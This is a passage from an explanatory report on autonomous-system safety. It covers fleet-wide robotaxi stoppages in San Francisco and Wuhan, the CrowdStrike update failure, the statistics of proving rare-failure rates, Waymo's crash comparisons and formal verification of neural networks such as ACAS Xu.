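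The company has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals spike. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to ask for confirmation, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Marking the region is a good fix for dark signals because it removes the requests instead of answering them faster. But the cars still have to receive the blackout notice, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks.

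The next mass stoppage followed the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars stuck in traffic apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Waymo employees and the fire department needed several hours to clear them.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said 100 or more cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers did not want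 to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours.

Police said nobody was injured, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger told Wang that his car had stopped on an elevated ring road and that nobody at customer service answered. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

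The police attributed the outage to a "system failure", which describes the failure but not the fault that caused it, and said the cause was still under investigation. More specific explanations come only from the press. About half an hour after the ring road stop, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's servers rather than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected either the communication link or a flaw in the algorithms. They thought the problem had triggered a "safe stop" whose designers might not have allowed for many cars stopping together. Zhu and the analysts were inferring the cause from the pattern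 of the stoppage. Baidu had given no explanation when Wang's article appeared, and no official finding on the cause seems to have followed.

On 14 April, three Chinese ministries told local authorities to inspect their road tests of such vehicles. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) links the order to the Wuhan incident. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, which prevented companies from adding driverless taxis to their fleets, starting pilot projects or expanding to more cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

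It is unclear whether the halt is still in force. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* gives a ministry licence figure for 2026, but this may include licences from before the halt or for other kinds of vehicle. In August, Chinese authorities proposed a road safety law with specific duties for driverless vehicles and their manufacturers, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

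### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest example of a harmful update sent to many computers at once did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file describing new things to look for. The file was the first to check a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist. The mismatch had caused no trouble for months because earlier files never used the 21st value. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic check let the file through.

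The program runs in the core of Windows, where an invalid memory access makes the whole computer halt. Halting is a sensible precaution for one computer, because continuing could corrupt its data. But many of the computers loaded the same file when they restarted, and halted again.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. Hospitals postponed operations, family doctors in England lost access to patient records, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble handling calls. Recovery took days because technicians often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

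Some customers had stayed one version behind so that any bug in a new version would hit others first. This did not protect them, because the delay applied only to the program and not to the data files it used. A driverless fleet receives map changes and new settings as well as new software, and any of these could stop the cars.

### Countermeasures and their costs

In a staged release, a company installs an update on a few machines first and continues only if they work properly. This would have worked well for CrowdStrike, because its file crashed computers almost at once. A trial on 1% of the machines would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages.

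Staged releases are much weaker against rare faults. Forty cars that run for a day accumulate 960 hours. If a fault stops a car once in 10,000 hours, there is only about a 9% chance that it will appear during the trial, and a fault that occurs only during a citywide blackout will almost certainly not appear. Staging also leaves most of the fleet on the old software for longer, which is dangerous when the update corrects a known hazard, such as driving into closed lanes. Staging would not have prevented the San Francisco stoppage, because the confirmation requests were not new.

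Another countermeasure is to divide the fleet between separate groups of servers. Suppose one group serves 1,000 cars and fails once a year. If the company replaces it with five groups of 200 cars, and each also fails once a year, the average number of stopped cars per year stays the same:

1 × 1,000 = 5 × 200

But if the harm grows with the square of the number of cars that stop together, it falls to a fifth:

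5 × 200² = 200,000, compared with 1 × 1,000² = 1,000,000

The exact square relationship between stopped cars and harm is an assumption, but separation helps whenever doubling the number of stopped cars more than doubles the harm. The drawbacks are that the company has more equipment to maintain and has five small outages a year instead of one large one.

Giving each city its own servers keeps a failure from spreading between cities, but all the cars in the affected city still stop. If neighbouring cars are instead split among five server groups, a failure in one group leaves four out of five cars running on every street. With either design, the groups need to receive updates at different times, or one bad release will disable them all. Separate servers also don't help when a blackout hits the streets where the cars are driving.

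A car that can operate without a network connection doesn't have to join a queue for help. Zhu argued after the Wuhan outage that cars should be able to pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes. The cost is the loss of a second opinion. Suppose a car crossing a dark intersection has a one in 100,000 chance of a collision if it decides alone, and one in a million if an assistant confirms. Over 7,000 crossings, deciding alone adds

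7,000 × (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.06 collisions

or one in about 16 such blackouts. That might be worth accepting to keep ambulances moving, but the company would have to know both rates. A disconnected car also can't receive an order to keep away from a fire. And if 800 cars all decide to park, they need almost 5 kilometres of free kerb, at 6 metres each.

Spare remote staff are expensive because they have little to do on a normal day. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them had been on duty and helping only the 829 cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12 cars. A proposed amendment to a California bill, SB 1246, would have required one remote worker for every five driverless taxis, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That would be 166 people for 829 cars. If each car needs help 3% of the time, each worker would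 be busy for 15% of a shift. Staff from other cities could fill in more cheaply, unless a bad update has stopped the cars there too.

The law California enacted in September 2026 seems to take a different approach, since the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no fixed ratio. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. In a fleet-wide failure that may endanger traffic or delay emergency crews, they must immediately tell the local authorities where their cars are, and send technicians to cars they cannot recover remotely.

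A company could also limit how many cars are in an area at once, so that a shared failure doesn't leave too many stopped there. The limit has to apply before a failure, because a car that cannot continue safely has to stop even if 50 others already have. If a district can tolerate 20 stopped cars, and the worst foreseeable event would stop a quarter of those present, the company should allow no more than 80 there at once. The drawback is that the limit restricts service most on busy evenings.

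The company could instead impose the limit only when signs of trouble appear. In San Francisco, Waymo would have had to decide sooner, since it kept its service running for almost an hour after the requests surged. It told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. New state rules also allow the California DMV to restrict a company's fleet size or operating area when public safety requires it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

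### Can a guarantee for one car cover a city?

The safety targets discussed so far limit harm per hour for a single machine. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars. In the first, each car is stuck in traffic for one hour in every 10,000, independently of the others. Usually no car is stuck, and ten are practically never stuck at once. In the second, all 1,000 cars are stuck together for one hour in every 10,000, or about once in 14 months. Every car has the same record in both fleets, so a guarantee about a single car could be true of both, even though only the second fleet regularly brings a city's traffic to a halt.

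Crash statistics also leave out this kind of harm. At the March hearing, Waymo said that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, but that figure does not include a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

Smith wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition. He argues that if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it may not deserve to count as fully responsible for its own fallback. This rule would have helped in both cities. But it applies to each car separately, and whether a stop is safe also depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby.

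A guarantee for a city would have to cover the fleet as a whole. For example, it might allow only one event every ten years in which more than 20 cars stop in traffic within the same square kilometre for over ten minutes. Choosing such numbers is difficult. An early version of SB 1246 treated any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles as a fleet-wide emergency. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that this might overload emergency officials with reports of minor incidents, and suggested revising the number, proportion or density of vehicles that would count.

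A company can control how many cars it sends into a district and, to some extent, where they stop, so it can promise to limit the blockage. It can't promise to limit the resulting harm, which also depends on things it doesn't control, such as the power grid, the mobile network and the route of an ambulance. Two companies' fleets that rely on the same mobile network could each stay within their own limit and still block a district together, so an authority responsible for all the fleets would have to set a joint limit.

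San Francisco cannot do this itself, because the state regulates driverless taxis. In January 2026, the city's transport agency asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to consider disaster preparedness in relation to the size of a fleet and the company's resources for dealing with a fleet-wide failure (SFMTA, 2026). Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address, but the delayed ambulance is a strong argument against that view.

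## How much testing a guarantee would need

Anyone who sets a limit on harm, for one car or a whole fleet, needs evidence that the system will stay within it. The obvious way to get this evidence is to run the system and count its failures, but when failures are rare, this takes far longer than most people expect.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Testers who want 95% confidence choose t so that a system exactly at the limit would get through the test only 5% of the time:

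e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average takes 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, or three times the target time between failures. For the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, it takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Reaching 99% confidence takes 4.6 times the target time instead of three. If the system fails once during the test, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 times the target time.

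The 95% means that a system at the limit would have passed the test only one time in 20. It is not the chance that this system is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

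The rule also requires that inputs occur in the test exactly as often as they will in future use, and that testers notice every failure (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*). In one of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing without jamming would have missed this dependence, no matter how many hours it ran.

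For a protective system that acts only on demand, testers count demands instead of hours. Littlewood reports that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. He also reports that engineers ran such a test on Sizewell B's primary protection system. This was feasible because they could create the demands artificially rather than wait for the reactor to go wrong.

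Without artificial demands, a last layer of protection takes as long to test as the whole machine. In the earlier example, the layer was allowed to fail only once in a million demands, so testers would need 3 million demands. The AI produces one every 1,000 hours, so the test would again take 3 billion hours. Artificial demands are faster, but they count only if they resemble those the AI's errors will create.

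### Why finding and fixing bugs does not help enough

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once. The last column shows three times their figures, which is how long the system would have to run without failing to give 95% confidence that its failure rate is that low.

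| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure | Time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 340,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 34,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 340 years |

But developers fix each bug they find, so the program improves during testing, and a statistical model can extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, on 0.26% after the third and on 0.08% after the sixth. On average, each fix cut the failure rate by about three quarters.

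At ten inputs a second, the target of one failure in a billion missions allows a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, which takes 340,000 years at ten a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These waits are shorter than the 1.14 million years in the table, but they are still long because the last bug is necessarily almost as rare as the failures the target permits.

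Debugging real systems brings the same diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood describes, testers needed almost 12 times as much running time to make the average interval between failures 3.6 times longer. The reason may be that many faults are very rare. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of operation.

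A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the record from before the fix contains no information about it. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change.

### Starting from a reason to trust the system

These calculations ignore everything engineers know about a system except its test record. If they considered every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, a system that had run for n hours without failing would run for another m hours with probability

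n / (n + m)

This gives even odds for another n hours but only a 9% chance for another 10n.

Engineers often know much more about a program than test results show. If they have checked the requirements, reviewed every line of a short program and proved parts of it correct, they may be 95% sure that it contains no dangerous fault. Bayesian inference combines such a prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the part of the prior they can defend, here the 95%, and assume the worst about the rest.

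Let θ be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let it fail at rate λ. After n hours without a failure,

P(failure in the next m hours) = (1 − θ) × e^(−λn) × (1 − e^(−λm)) / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λn))

A conservative estimate uses the λ that makes this probability largest. This is an intermediate rate, because a very high rate would almost certainly have caused a failure in the first n hours, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one in the next m. With θ = 0.95 and m = 10n, the worst case is about one failure in 4n hours. The formula then gives a 3.6% chance of failure, so the system has at least a 96% chance of running for another 10n hours. Bloomfield and Rushby say that n hours without failure make another 10n likely if there was already strong reason to think the system free of faults.

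Most of this confidence existed before the test, though. Somebody who is 95% sure that a system has no fault is already at least 95% sure that it will survive any future period. To reach 99% from the same starting point, the forecast can cover only about 0.7n hours. The prior belief also has to be justified. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a claimed risk of one in 10 million per mission, with a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the risk is really one in 100. The average risk is then

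0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or 10,000 times the claimed figure.

The tenfold forecast allows a staged argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new system may eventually have to run for a billion hours without a catastrophe, but its first few copies might run for only 100,000 hours in the first year. Testing for 10,000 hours would support a forecast for that first year. If the year passes without a failure, the record supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

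Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for expanding a fleet. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the risk of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. Driving continuously, 1,000 cars would reach a horizon of a million hours in about six weeks, and 10,000 cars would reach it in about four days. Expanding in stages gives a fault more opportunity to appear while few copies are in use, but it does not remove the original 5% doubt.

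Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this argument may not apply to learned components, because nobody understands a large neural network well enough to justify the 95%. Engineers usually know that the network gets some images wrong, so the probability that it is free of faults is close to zero. A simple guard, such as a geofence, is a much better candidate.

### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the three-over-rate rule to driverless cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes

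3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Strigini (2021) restates this as 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. A car that is meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers would need 27.5 billion miles.

Bishop and colleagues report that conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than the target. But that belief seems hard to justify for a car that relies on machine learning, and it is a much stronger claim than the one the test is supposed to establish.

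### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. It publishes the most detailed crash statistics of any driverless car company, based on the reports it must file with NHTSA.

Waymo bases its comparison on police records and mileage estimates for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Both counts include every crash regardless of who was at fault. The numbers of crashes in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the approximate 95% intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own counts.

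| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national average rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, we could only just be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than average. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

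The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They considered a police report at least possible for 22% of the crashes.

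*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an IIHS press release, reports that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% if only chance is counted. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reports included no deaths, but this is weak evidence because the national average would predict only about half a death in 50 million miles.

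Critics point to several weaknesses in such comparisons:

- **Roads:** The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's figures leave them out too, so they say nothing about the freeway construction zones that led to California's ban.
- **Empty cars:** Waymo's cars often drive without passengers, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.
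- **The comparison group:** The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models. Injury claims were 90% lower, against 92% lower than for all cars, so the age of the cars explains little. Drunk drivers are harder to exclude, because nobody records how many miles they drive.
- **Judgement:** Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the crash reports was subjective. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

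None of these seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries on city streets. However, the result covers only Waymo. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, each update would reset the count to zero. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months. If it released a new version every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles before the next replaced it.

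At current rates, Waymo's cars have about 11 injury crashes in 17 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, they would have about 22, and the company would probably notice. Over the same distance, they have only about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death, so the company could not detect a doubling. Companies can check each version for common kinds of harm, but for the worst kinds they have to assume that the new version resembles the old ones.

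Some evidence supports that assumption. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate. After years of updates and expansion, the figure is now 82%. This suggests that Waymo's process for developing and releasing software has worked well on average, but one bad release would hardly change a total built up over years.

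Retraining the AI also affects the evidence that its guard works. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that the new version makes different errors, so the guard has to deal with different failures. The same guard that caught every mistake the old model made may miss some of the new model's mistakes.

If a change is probably harmless, an assessor can keep some of the old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, a car has driven through the winter and now faces summer with the same software. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On conservative assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter scenarios help less and less, because they cannot remove the assessor's 10%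 doubt about summer. The calculation does not yet cover software updates, where that doubt may be harder to estimate.

### New cities

Roads differ as much as software versions do. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

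A new city's record can establish little at first. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, and by the end of that month its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo lists this as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 15% chance of the same record. The evidence on injuries of any kind is much stronger, because the cars had about 7 crashes that caused one, compared with the 56 expected of human drivers.

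Some conditions are missing from the record. None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither the 271 million miles nor the human comparison covers driving in snow. Before expanding to a snowy city, Waymo needs other evidence, such as supervised test drives or simulation.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of virtual cars at once, repeat a dangerous scene with small changes and test every new version of the software on the same scenes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replayed them with its software in control. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

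That is useful evidence about the kinds of crashes human drivers have, but machines can also crash in new ways. Engineers who studied only human crashes would have had no reason to simulate a car that fails to locate a woman lying underneath it and then pulls over.

The failure rate on real roads has two parts:

real rate = rate in situations the simulator reproduces correctly + rate in all other situations

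Suppose a car completes billions of simulated miles without a fatal error, but once every 10 million real miles it meets something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. If it makes a fatal mistake in one in ten of those cases, that adds 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, about the human rate, and more simulation would never reveal it. To show that this added risk is below 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, testers would need about 300 million real miles, the kind of test simulation was meant to replace.

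Simulation is much better at exposing a bad system than at confirming that a good one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They found that it had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and estimated that it would crash about once in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to show that such a system isn't ready for public roads, but it would have to be extraordinarily accurate to confirm a rate of one death in several hundred million miles.

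### Safer on average

Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The reduction is an average over places, software versions and kinds of crash. The rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was 93% lower, but the rate of those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another was only 48% lower.

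No amount of testing can show that a car will never cause harm. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, which shrinks with every mile but never reaches zero. Waymo's cars have already been in about 183 crashes that injured someone. Waymo does not publish how many of these its cars caused, because it regards fault as a legal matter.

Even a very low average rate of harm adds up when there are many machines. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If cars with Waymo's rate of serious crashes drove all those miles, they would be involved in about 35,000 crashes a year that seriously injured or killed someone. Human drivers at the rate in Waymo's comparison would be involved in almost 700,000. The first estimate is based on three crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7,000 to 100,000. It also assumes that freeways and country roads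 are no more dangerous than city streets.

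## What can be proved mathematically about learned components

A mathematical proof can establish something that no amount of testing can, namely that a particular failure never happens. To prove something about a neural network f, an engineer defines a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to show that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

For example, X could contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level in each pixel value, and Y every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A colour picture 32 pixels square has more than 10^1,400 such variations, too many to test. The verifier either proves that every input in X gives an output in Y, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time. A proof doesn't cover inputs outside X.

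### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, a and b:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

output = a + b

The step max(0, …), called ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and is one of the most common formulas in neural networks. Suppose an output above 1.5 would be dangerous. The output equals the gap between x and y, so it can never exceed 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the formulas.

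The simplest method is to calculate interval bounds, which are a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value. Since x and y lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2, which is correct but too wide to rule out an output above 1.5. The range is too wide because the method ignores the fact that a and b can't both be positive at the same time, and so can't both be 1.

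Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose one layer turns two values u and v, each between −1 and 1, into s = u + v and d = u − v, and the next layer calculates (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2. (For simplicity, these layers leave out ReLU.) Together the two layers return u and v, so the true range of each output is still −1 to 1. But the interval bounds for s and d are −2 to 2, and so are the bounds for the outputs, twice as wide as the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds are about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times too wide.

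Better verifiers bound each unit by a straight line instead of a single number. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. So in the first network

a ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 and b ≤ (y − x + 1)/2

When the verifier adds these, x and y cancel, leaving a + b ≤ 1, which proves the output safe. In larger networks the straight lines leave gaps too, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

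To get an exact answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. With every unit fixed as on or off, the network's output is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. Two units have at most four combinations, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore use bounds to rule out groups of combinations at once, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

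This usually saves a lot of work, but it isn't guaranteed to. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode logic puzzles. Solving a puzzle means setting a list of variables to true or false so that many short conditions all hold. Each network can produce a particular output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest ones. The best tools still solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, each with up to 100 variables.

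### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored the best advice for each situation in a large table, but the table took up too much memory, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and no turn.

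In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on these networks, a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems with linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for guards. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs keep failing. One of the ten properties they checked was that the network never advises against turning when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

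Those original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, which would not necessarily cause a collision.

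ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are physical quantities, so a situation like "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of numbers. The proofs cover the system's advice, but not a sensor that reports the wrong distance or an aircraft that turns too slowly.

### The 2026 competition

The main part of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 questions. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them by combining linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on six sets of questions. All but the first set are about whether small changes to a picture's pixels can alter the network's answer.

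| Task | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
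| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Other things clearly matter besides a network's size. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network, perhaps partly because some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It did much worse on the transformers, which are the type of network behind large language models and contain more complicated formulas than ReLU. The percentages don't measure how robust networks are in general, because the people who set the questions often removed those a simple method could answer.

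For 36 of the 45 questions about the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN found a small change to the input that alters the network's answer. A faster verifier would not help with these, because the property being checked is false.

Engineers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten categories. It labels 84% of them correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the label is right and stays right when every pixel value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy drops to 57% and the proven share to 35%.

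Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported verdict in the main part of the competition, and the winner gave one. Some claims can't be checked, because the rules require evidence only for counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported verdicts elsewhere. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

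Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. An input very close to a limit can therefore be proved safe and still get a wrong answer on the machine. A proof about a network's formulas also does not cover calculation errors caused by a defective chip.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

What a carmaker would like to prove is something like

f(x) = "pedestrian" for every picture x that shows a pedestrian

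The requirement that a network recognize every picture of a person is easy to write, but nobody can define that set of pictures in terms of pixels. It includes pictures of people in costumes, people half hidden by a van and people lying in the road, but not pictures of statues or posters. If engineers could define the set, they could program the definition directly and would not need a trained network. Rueß and Burton call such a discrepancy between what people intend and what they specify a "semantic gap".

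Researchers therefore prove robustness instead, a much weaker property. The proof starts from one photograph and covers only pictures that are almost identical to it. If the network mistakes the pedestrian in that photograph for a lamp post, a verifier may be able to prove that it will make the same mistake on those pictures. The proof may not even cover the next frame from the camera. For example, if a pedestrian whose coat has a brightness of 40 out of 255 moves one pixel sideways in front of a wall with a brightness of 200, values along her outline change by 160, far more than the 2 or 8 levels in the proofs above.

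Some of the competition's questions use more meaningful sets of pictures. In one group of questions, the camera moves instead of the pixels changing independently, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 56 mph covers in less than a millionth of a second. α,β-CROWN also proved 66 of 72 properties for object detection, the task closest to what a driverless car does, but those pictures are only 52 pixels square.

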